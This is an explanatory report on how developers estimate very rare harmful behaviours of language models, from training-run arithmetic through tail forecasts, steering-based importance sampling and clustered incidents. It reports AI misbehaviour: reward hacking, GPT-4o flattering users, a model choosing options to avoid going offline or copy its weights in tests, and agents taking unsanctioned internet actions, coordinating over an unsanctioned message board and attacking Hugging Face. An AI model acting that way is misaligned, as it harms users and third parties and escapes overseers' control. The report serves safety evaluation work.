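The questions were less varied than one might assume from the number of outputs. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, so the set held roughly 208,000 different questions, all from mathematics, programming and logic.

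*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a much larger run. Its biggest experiment trained small models to solve mazes over 9,000 steps, with a batch size of 256 and 128 attempts per maze. If the batch size counts mazes, the total is 295 million attempts, or 12% of a reference day. However, a maze solver takes far less compute to run than a chatbot. The standard setup for mathematics in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses 768 outputs per step, so matching the reference day would take 3.3 million steps.

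Runs for agents can be much smaller, at least when we count episodes. *Player-1* (2026) compares ways of training a game-playing agent with 25,600 episodes each. The robot planner in *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) learned from 2,304 episodes, which supplied 26,052 responses for training. Commercial developers may use far more than any of these, but outputs take a lot of computing time to generate. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 60 training steps and found that generating outputs took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model wrote long chains of reasoning.

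### Why an unsampled behaviour gets no direct signal

DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the others to the same question. If r is an answer's reward, the method calculates its *advantage*:

**A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. An answer that the model could have written but did not has no reward, so the update contains no term for it.

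A simplified model shows what happens to such an answer. Imagine a model that stores a separate score for every possible answer to a question and converts the scores into probabilities. The 16 advantages add up to zero, and as a result their effects on the score of any unsampled answer cancel out. Its probability may still move a little, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but it moves by the same factor for every unsampled answer, harmful or harmless. (DeepSeek's method also includes a small penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, but it calculates the penalty from the same 16 answers.)

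Even when a behaviour appears in training samples, it gets no useful signal if the reward ignores it. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's answers only for correctness and format. A correct solution that included an insult would have earned full marks, and if most of the other answers were wrong, the update would have made both the solution and the insult more likely.

There is also no signal when every answer in a group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training run for a programming agent in which the system collected an average of 1,393 episodes per step to get about 1,024 usable ones. Roughly a quarter of the episodes therefore had no influence on the model.

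In a real language model, answers share the same parameters instead of having separate scores, so an update based on 16 answers also changes the probabilities of others. But nothing in the update depends on whether an unsampled behaviour is good or bad.

### Absent from training but expected in use

The table shows how likely a behaviour is to be absent from a training run and how often it would then occur in use. For now, we assume that p is the same in training and in use.

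| Probability per response (p) | Chance of no case in 5.3 million outputs | Chance of no case in 295 million outputs | Expected events on the reference day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | practically 0% | 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 59% | practically 0% | 250 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 95% | 5% | 25 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.5% | 74% | 2.5 |
| 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.8% | 89% | 1 |

In a training run the size of R1-Zero's, a behaviour is more likely than not to be absent if p is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. On the reference day, it is expected at least once if p is above 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If p is between these values, users would encounter the behaviour 1 to 325 times a day, although the training run probably never sampled it. Over a year of reference days, the threshold for one expected event falls to about 10⁻¹², and the range then covers five orders of magnitude.

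A run as large as the maze experiment would narrow the range, but a single case among 295 million outputs might have little effect on the model. The resulting update would make one answer less likely in one context, and thousands of later updates could reverse that change.

In practice, p differs between training and use, sometimes in the developer's favour. In the earlier example, one message in a million is of an odd type that produces the behaviour one time in a thousand, so p in ordinary traffic is one in a billion. If the developer made such messages 1% of the training questions, p in training would be one in 100,000, and a run of 5.3 million outputs would include about 53 cases of the behaviour. Developers can therefore train against a very rare behaviour if they know which inputs cause it.

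The model also changes throughout training, so only the last outputs of a run can serve as a test of something close to the model that users get. If none of R1-Zero's final 8,192 outputs showed the behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3.7 in 10,000 on its rate, or up to 915,000 events on the reference day.

### Whether training on other outputs is enough

Training may make a rare behaviour less frequent even if that behaviour never appears in a training sample. The rare behaviour may be an extreme version of a common one. For example, a model that invents a whole set of test results once in a billion responses may also slightly misrepresent its work once in a thousand. Penalising the common version changes parameters that also produce the rare one, so both could become less frequent. If both rates fell a thousandfold, the expected count of the rare behaviour would fall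 from 2.5 on the reference day to one every 400 days.

There is good evidence that training changes a model's behaviour beyond the outputs it samples. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) shows that such an improvement can come from few outputs. A model trained only to imitate the 4,096 outputs from the last step of a run did as well on the MATH-500 test problems as the model from the full run, and about half of those outputs were enough.

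Safety training uses this kind of generalisation deliberately. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a second model on them to score new responses. This second model can penalise a dangerous answer that resembles the labelled ones, even if nobody has labelled that exact kind. But DeepSeek used preference-based rewards and general instructions only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage. If each step again had 512 outputs, those steps covered at most 205,000 outputs, about as many as the model would produce in seven seconds of the reference day.

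Pessimists can point to the history of software testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control program that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up first, and each later repair made less difference. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If reinforcement learning also corrects failures roughly in the order it samples them, it would correct the rarest ones last.

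The comparison holds only if rare behaviours resemble separate bugs. Repairing one line of a program usually does not fix an unrelated fault elsewhere, whereas one update to a language model can affect many behaviours. An update can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much it can reduce reliability.

DeepSeek saw side effects of this sort. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning, although DeepSeek gave no reward for doing so. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. It also kept the preference-based stage of training short because more steps could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking is another example of a new unwanted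 behaviour appearing in a new model.

Neither set of results can be used to estimate probabilities this low. Two models can perform equally well on a test of 500 mathematics problems even if their rates of a one-in-a-million behaviour differ a thousandfold. The side effects show that training can create unwanted behaviour, but they were common enough for developers to notice, so they don't show how often training creates behaviour too rare to notice. *Player-1* has a similar limitation. Its agent's use of combined actions, such as moving while turning the camera, rose from 64.7% of turns at the start of training to 93.2% at the end, with no explicit reward for them. But such actions were in the samples from the start, and they probably helped the agent earn its other rewards.

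The pessimists have a stronger argument, which is that real inputs differ from training inputs. Littlewood and Strigini note that software can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one setting from tests in another. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions from three subjects and found its abilities limited in writing and general question answering. Good behaviour may carry over just as poorly to messages unlike any in training.

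Developers can reduce this difference. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming agent trained in environments built to match real sessions in the Cursor code editor as closely as possible. In later stages, the developers gave extra weight to harder tasks, which improves an agent's skill but makes the mix of tasks less like ordinary use. Even a close imitation of typical sessions would contain few unusual ones.

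The optimistic view is therefore most plausible when the rare behaviour is an extreme form of a common behaviour that the developer penalises. It is much less plausible when the behaviour depends on an unusual input, because training updates on ordinary questions give little reason to expect any particular response to that input.

A developer could test the optimistic view directly on a behaviour common enough to count, say one in 10,000 responses. The developer would remove every output that shows the behaviour from the training batches, about 530 outputs in a run the size of R1-Zero's, and compare its rate before and after training. A million responses sampled before training would contain about 100 cases. If training on everything else cut the rate tenfold, a million sampled afterwards would contain about 10, a difference far too large to be chance. To repeat the experiment with a one-in-a-billion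 behaviour, the developer would need a way to estimate its probability without waiting for it to appear.

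## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, researchers can calculate the chance of a particular reply without waiting for the model to produce it. They give the model the finished reply, read off the probability of each token given the text before it, and multiply these probabilities together. If a reply has ten tokens, each with a probability of one quarter, its probability is about one in a million. The calculation takes one pass through the text, instead of the roughly one million samples needed on average to see the reply once.

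A model can put the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways, so the chance of one wording in answer to one input may be far below the chance of the behaviour. The probability of the behaviour, p, is also an average over all the inputs that users send, most of which nobody has tested. Any estimate of a very small p therefore depends on an assumption about replies and inputs outside the sample.

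### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of queries to forecast three quantities for a much larger set. *Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries of a deployment. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when the model answers each of the n queries once.

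These measures can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query passes the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk in their tests even where no single query was likely to elicit the behaviour.

### A line through the largest probabilities

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, so Q(100) is the threshold for the top 1% of queries. Q(n) serves as the forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries. An evaluation of 1,000 queries gives Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000), but forecasting Q(1,000,000) requires a rule for how Q(n) grows with n.

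The rule is simplest if we convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

**ψ = −ln(−ln p)**

The score rises with p. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and 0.4 for a probability of one half.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible patterns for the largest values in a big sample. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

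**ln S(ψ) = b − kψ**

where b and k are constants and k is positive. At the score that belongs to Q(n), the share is 1/n by definition, so

−ln n = b − kψ, which gives ψ = (ln n + b) ÷ k.

Writing ψ as −ln(−ln Q(n)) and taking exponentials turns this into a power law:

**−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−1/k), with C = e^(−b/k)**

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln Q(n) by a constant factor. (Jones and colleagues subtract b in their printed formula, where this one adds it. Theirs does not follow from the line before it, but the power law has the same exponent.) Jones and colleagues estimate the constants by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation.

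Suppose, for illustration, that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁵. The exponent rises from −6 to −5, so each further tenfold increase in Q's input multiplies the exponent by 5/6.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 0.00007 |
| 1 million | 2.89 | 0.0013 |
| 1 billion | 1.67 | 0.02 |

The 1,000-query evaluation would not have shown the behaviour, but the worst of a billion queries would produce it about one time in 50.

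The forecast is very sensitive to the evaluation. If the top 0.1% had an elicitation probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for a billion queries would be 0.08. If it were 5 × 10⁻⁶, the forecast would be 0.003. An uncertainty of a factor of two either way at a thousand queries becomes a 27-fold range at a billion.

Forecasting the expected count can take less extrapolation than forecasting the single worst query, provided that the tail follows the line. In this example, the elicitation probabilities of the top 1% of queries add up to about 60 expected events per billion queries. Only about 4% of those events come from queries rarer than one in a million. Most come from queries between the top 0.1% and the top millionth, which are numerous but each unlikely to elicit the behaviour. The other 99% of queries would add further events, but the evaluation measures their probabilities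 directly.

Jones and colleagues have a fairly loose reason for expecting a Gumbel pattern. They draw an analogy with language model training, where a model's average error on new text falls predictably as training increases. Their main evidence is how well the line predicted results in practice.

### How the forecasts performed

The largest tests concerned misuse. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 items of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers then computed the chance that various versions of Claude would answer with one fixed harmful sentence, or with a key word from it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the actual results.

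They also tested a simpler *log-normal* baseline, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve and uses the average and spread of the ordinary queries to predict the extreme ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
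| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes only one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

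The Gumbel method's average error fell from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude as the evaluation grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the baseline hardly improved. The Gumbel method also made the more dangerous error, underestimating the worst-query risk, less often (34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline).

To estimate aggregate risk, the researchers simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000. An average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 20. That would be a poor measurement of a common failure, but when the evaluation never produced the failure, the usual alternative is an upper limit from the rule of three.

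A chosen sentence only stands in for useful instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each reply contained the key word anywhere. The average error for the worst query was just 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 500 samples cannot give a nonzero estimate below 0.002, so this test did not measure the error on very small probabilities.

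In the tests on misaligned actions, which involved no attempt at misuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which gave it more power, kept it from going offline, or moved its weights or other important information elsewhere. The tests used 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. The error for the worst prompt was very small, partly because one of two options rarely has a very low probability. When no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option more likely than the other, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended tasks.

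### From thousands of queries to billions

These deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. Going from 1,000 queries to the reference day's 2.5 billion is an increase of 6.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to such volumes, since the line only has to continue a little further on a logarithmic chart. But their own results are a reason for caution, because when they used forecasts to decide which of two models should search for harmful queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the excess grew the further they extrapolated.

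An evaluation would need 2.5 million queries to stay within three orders of magnitude of the reference day's volume. OpenAI's replay study used about 1.3 million conversations, which would reduce the gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. However, the study graded replies without estimating each conversation's elicitation probability, so a forecast would need much more computation per conversation.

Forecasts can also fail because deployment inputs differ from evaluation inputs. In the misuse tests, a single set of instructions generated all the queries about an item, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same pool. Real traffic mixes many kinds of message, and the mix changes. In the earlier example, one message in a million is of an odd type with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. An evaluation of 1,000 messages has a 0.1% chance of including one. A line could fit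 the other messages perfectly and still miss the only type that produces the behaviour.

### Sampling some groups more than others

Researchers who know which messages are risky can sample more of them. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the traffic into groups, measure the failure rate in each, and weight each rate by the group's share of real traffic to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose 1% of messages concern a sensitive subject, on which the model fails once in 1,000 responses, and that it fails once in a million on everything else. The true p is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A uniform sample of 100,000 responses would contain 1.1 failures on average and has a 33% chance of containing none. A researcher who instead takes 50,000 responses from each group would typically find something like this:

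| Group | Share of traffic | Responses graded | Failures | Weighted contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subject | 1% | 50,000 | 50 | 0.01 × 50 ÷ 50,000 = 10⁻⁵ |
| Everything else | 99% | 50,000 | 0 | 0.99 × 0 ÷ 50,000 = 0 |

With the weights, the 50 failures in 100,000 responses give an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000, or 25,000 events on the reference day, which is close to the truth. The unweighted rate of 50 in 100,000 would be 50 times too high.

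The zero in the second row still needs an upper limit. By the rule of three, 50,000 responses without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in 100,000. Since this group makes up 99% of traffic, it could add almost 150,000 events on the reference day, six times the estimate for the sensitive group. Stratified sampling measures known dangers efficiently, but the rest of the traffic still needs a large sample. The weights also have to be right, because if the sensitive subject accounted for 2% of traffic rather than 1%, its contribution would double.

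### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

*Importance sampling* extends the same correction to individual samples. Researchers draw from an altered distribution that produces the behaviour more often, then give each sample x the weight

**weight = probability of x in the original distribution ÷ probability of x in the altered distribution**

The average of the weights, counting zero for samples without the behaviour, estimates its original probability.

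Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to a model's replies to a single query. They make an unsafe copy of the model by *steering* it, which means changing its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as it writes. They find the change by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less.

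If the original writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the copy does so half the time, the copy's harmful replies have an average weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples, the copy would produce about 250 harmful replies, so the estimate of the original's rate would be 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would have only a 5% chance of producing any harmful reply.

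The weights can vary enormously because a reply's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the original gives each token of a 300-token reply a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the weight is 1.05³⁰⁰, or more than two million. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by steering the copy only moderately, blending its probabilities with the original's, and using the copy to generate only the start of the reply and the original to generate the rest.

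One study tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so a single answer per request would not have shown the difference between the two models.

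Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but direct sampling can check only the larger probabilities. With 10,000 direct samples per request, a request with a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply produces about ten, and the 95% interval for a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful replies. The method is therefore well supported for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. Some published estimates are much smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and nobody has checked those by counting.

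Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rephrasing raised the estimated probability ten-thousandfold, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other requests on the same subject, and a worse one to average traffic.

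To go from individual queries to a deployment, they use the formula

**chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n**

where τ is a threshold and F(τ) is the share of queries at or below it. If 99.9% of queries are below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 exceeds it is 63%. The forecasts were accurate when the researchers randomly put 30% of the 7,725 rephrased requests in the evaluation and 70% in the deployment. This was an easy test, because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the evaluation and probably contained rewordings of the same requests. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, the observed share F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives zero for any n. Going further requires a fitted tail like the Gumbel line, and importance sampling could supply the elicitation probabilities for that fit.

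### Why an unbiased estimate can still be too low

Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be much more likely to be too low than too high.

Suppose a model can produce a behaviour in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, so the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. An altered copy uses the first way half the time but is no more likely than the original to use the second. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second way never appears, and the estimate is close to 10⁻⁶, half the true value. In the remaining 0.1%, one sample with a weight of about 1 raises the estimate to around 10⁻³, which is 500 times too high. The average over all the tests is correct, but almost every researcher who ran a single test would get the low estimate and see no sign of a problem.

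Importance sampling also does not correct the grader's mistakes, because it estimates the chance that the grader flags a reply. For a behaviour this rare, even a few false positives could outnumber the real cases.

### Searching for inputs and extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the opposite case, in which the inputs are random and the model is deterministic. They generate random strings of tokens of a certain kind, such as English words or fragments of computer code. Their models always choose the most probable next token, and they estimate how often that is a particular token.

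The setting is artificial but allows a thorough check. The models were small enough for the researchers to run each on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each of eight distributions and count the results. They then chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls. With that many calls, random sampling would almost always find nothing.

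Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. One treats each position separately and increases the probability of every input token that tends to favour the target token. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that make the target more likely, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal computation, so they don't need to find an input that produces the rare output. Just before choosing a token, the model represents the text as a list of 512 numbers. *Quadratic logit decomposition* splits each list into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. For example, a rare output might require two independent conditions, each of which occurs in one input in 10,000. In a sample of 65,000 inputs, each condition would occur about six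 or seven times, but almost certainly no input would have both. Recombining the parts gives more than four billion artificial cases, about 40 of which have both conditions, which is enough to estimate the probability of 10⁻⁸. The last method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

The table converts the average squared errors of Wu and Hilton into typical factors.

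| Method | Smallest model (1 layer) | Largest model (4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13-fold | 14-fold |
| Bell curve | 11-fold | 12-fold |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4-fold | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6-fold | 5-fold |

Importance sampling did best. Its random-walk version had the advantage in the largest model, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more there. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, which indicates that the two parts are not really independent.

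The factors in the table are optimistic. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so the researchers adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that these probabilities would be unknown in deployment, since they are what the methods are meant to estimate.

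The argument for extrapolating from activations is that the probability of some events is easy to estimate even when instances are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. A language model's rare behaviour could have a trigger that is just as hard to find. The evidence so far comes from single tokens and models with at most four layers, whereas the behaviours that worry developers involve long replies and sequences of actions.

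### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Multilevel splitting* treats a rare event as the last of several less rare steps, estimates the probability of each step given the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model writes far too much, using only the model's replies.

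For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies ran to at least 878 tokens. The researchers altered the prompts behind those replies bit by bit, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, until they again had a set of 1,000. The longest tenth of the new replies reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is

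0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

and it took 3,700 model calls. The same number of independent prompts would have given one such reply on average, too few for a useful estimate.

The result depends on what counts as a random prompt. Eshra and colleagues used strings of about 40 tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, which were not meant to imitate real users. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They present the figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates in deployment. In four cases they also sampled directly, and the average estimates agreed with the results. They don't claim that the estimates are accurate for probabilities much smaller than those.

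Splitting also requires a scale for how close a reply is to the event, such as the reply's length. Many harmful actions have no obvious scale of this kind, since an agent either deletes the database or does not. The model's probability of producing the harmful command could serve as the scale, but only for someone with access to that probability.

Parulekar and Liu combine splitting with the study of activations. Their method searches through possible internal states instead of possible prompts, moving towards states in which the target token scores higher. They tested it on small models like those in the earlier study. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, it was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on models with one or four layers and about as accurate on models with two. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition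 could be more accurate, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer overestimates.

### What each method assumes about the unseen tail

The odd one-in-a-million messages show how the assumptions differ.

| Method | Assumption about what nobody has sampled | When it would miss the odd messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel tail | The largest scores continue along a straight line | The evaluation includes only ordinary messages |
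| Stratified sampling | Researchers know the risky groups and their shares of traffic | The odd messages belong to "everything else" |
| Importance sampling | The altered distribution covers every important route to the behaviour | The search never produces an odd message |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Parts of the internal state vary independently | The sample contains no trace of either part |
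| Multilevel splitting | Small steps on the chosen scale lead to the event | Similar messages score no higher than others |

In each of these cases the estimate would probably be too low. Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. A Gumbel fit and an importance sampler that both start from the same 1,000 ordinary messages could agree closely and both be wrong. A search that starts from reports of strange conversations would complement them better, because one odd message is enough to define a new group for stratified sampling.

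Researchers can test any of these methods on behaviours common enough to count, as Wu and Hilton did with their 4.3 billion inputs. For a large model, developers can directly check a forecast of one in a billion only by using real traffic. Thirty reference days would produce about 75 events at that rate, enough to show whether the forecast was right to within a factor of two. The developer would need a monitor that catches most of the events, and either a false alarm rate below one per billion responses or enough people to review everything the monitor flags.

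## Clustered events and recorded incidents as a check on the arithmetic

Checking an expected count against real events is straightforward only if the events are independent. Suppose a service averages ten harmful events a day. If they are independent, the chance of a day without any is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, which is roughly one day in 60 years. But the average is also ten a day if 1,000 events occur on one day in every hundred and none occur on the other 99.

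There are many possibilities between these two. If events come in clusters of m, the clusters are independent, and the average is μ events a day, then there are μ ÷ m clusters a day and

**chance of an empty day = e^(−μ/m)**

| Events per cluster (m) | Clusters per year | Days without an event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,650 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 365 | 37% |
| 100 | 37 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 99% |

Clustering makes a clean record less reassuring. If events occurred independently at an average of ten a day, a month without any would be practically impossible. If instead each day had a 1% chance of a burst of 1,000 events, the average would be the same, but 74% of months would have no events. The rule of three then applies to days instead of responses, so it takes 300 clean days to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of days have a burst, even if each day has billions of responses. A record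 that includes a burst can overstate the rate. An operator who saw one in the first month would estimate 33 events a day, more than three times the true average.

### Why events arrive together

A model update can change the probability of a behaviour for every user within a day or two. A change to a shared prompt or tool can do the same for a smaller group. The business customer that makes 100 million requests a year makes about 274,000 a day. If an edit to its instructions makes one response in 1,000 go wrong, it will get about 274 bad responses a day until someone notices, while other customers get none from that edit.

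Users who keep repeating a request also produce clusters. If a request has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a forbidden answer, someone who repeats it 700 times has about a 50% chance of getting one, and can then pass on the wording that worked. Agents that share files, accounts or a place to leave messages can also influence each other. Some of these causes probably affect ordinary traffic, since OpenAI found that many misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use.

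### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

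OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week. Steady growth between the two June averages would give about 2 billion messages a day in late April, or 8 billion over the four days from the end of the rollout to the end of the rollback. GPT-4o's share of the replies is unknown. If it was half, and the update made one more reply in 1,000 harmful, the update would have caused 4 million additional harmful replies in those four days, before allowing for the partial fix on Sunday. Averaged over a year of GPT-4o's replies, the increase would be about one in 90,000.

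A larger test of the same kind would not have prevented this. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, and user approval is a poor way to detect a model that flatters users. In the formula 3 ÷ (r × n), the recall r was close to zero, so increasing n would have helped little. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

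The shared cause also made the fault easier to find and fix. OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of finishing the rollout, and a single rollback ended it for everyone. If the same number of sycophantic replies had been spread over several years, they might never have stood out.

### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller cluster in July 2026. Agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Two of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took these actions.

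| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 | 0.16 |

Calculating a rate per action requires the total number of actions, which AISI does not give. If each run had 300 actions, the total would be 36,600 and about one action in 1,900 would be unsanctioned. With 3,000 actions per run, the rate would be about one in 19,000.

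The 19 actions were not independent. AISI says they "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, 10 in 122 would have a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%, so the real uncertainty must be greater than that.

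The 8.2% rate can't meaningfully be applied to the 10 million daily episodes in the earlier example. Doing so would give 820,000 episodes with unsanctioned actions a day, but the test differed from ordinary use in nearly every important way. The task was to break into a simulated network, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and it says the configurations it used are not commercially available.

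The 8.2% is closer to an elicitation probability. Estimating p for ordinary use also requires knowing the share of real episodes in which an agent has a nearly impossible task, open internet access and no filter. Even then, the 21% for Mythos 5 comes from only 43 runs.

### When agents influence one another

Earlier in July, agents in a security test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

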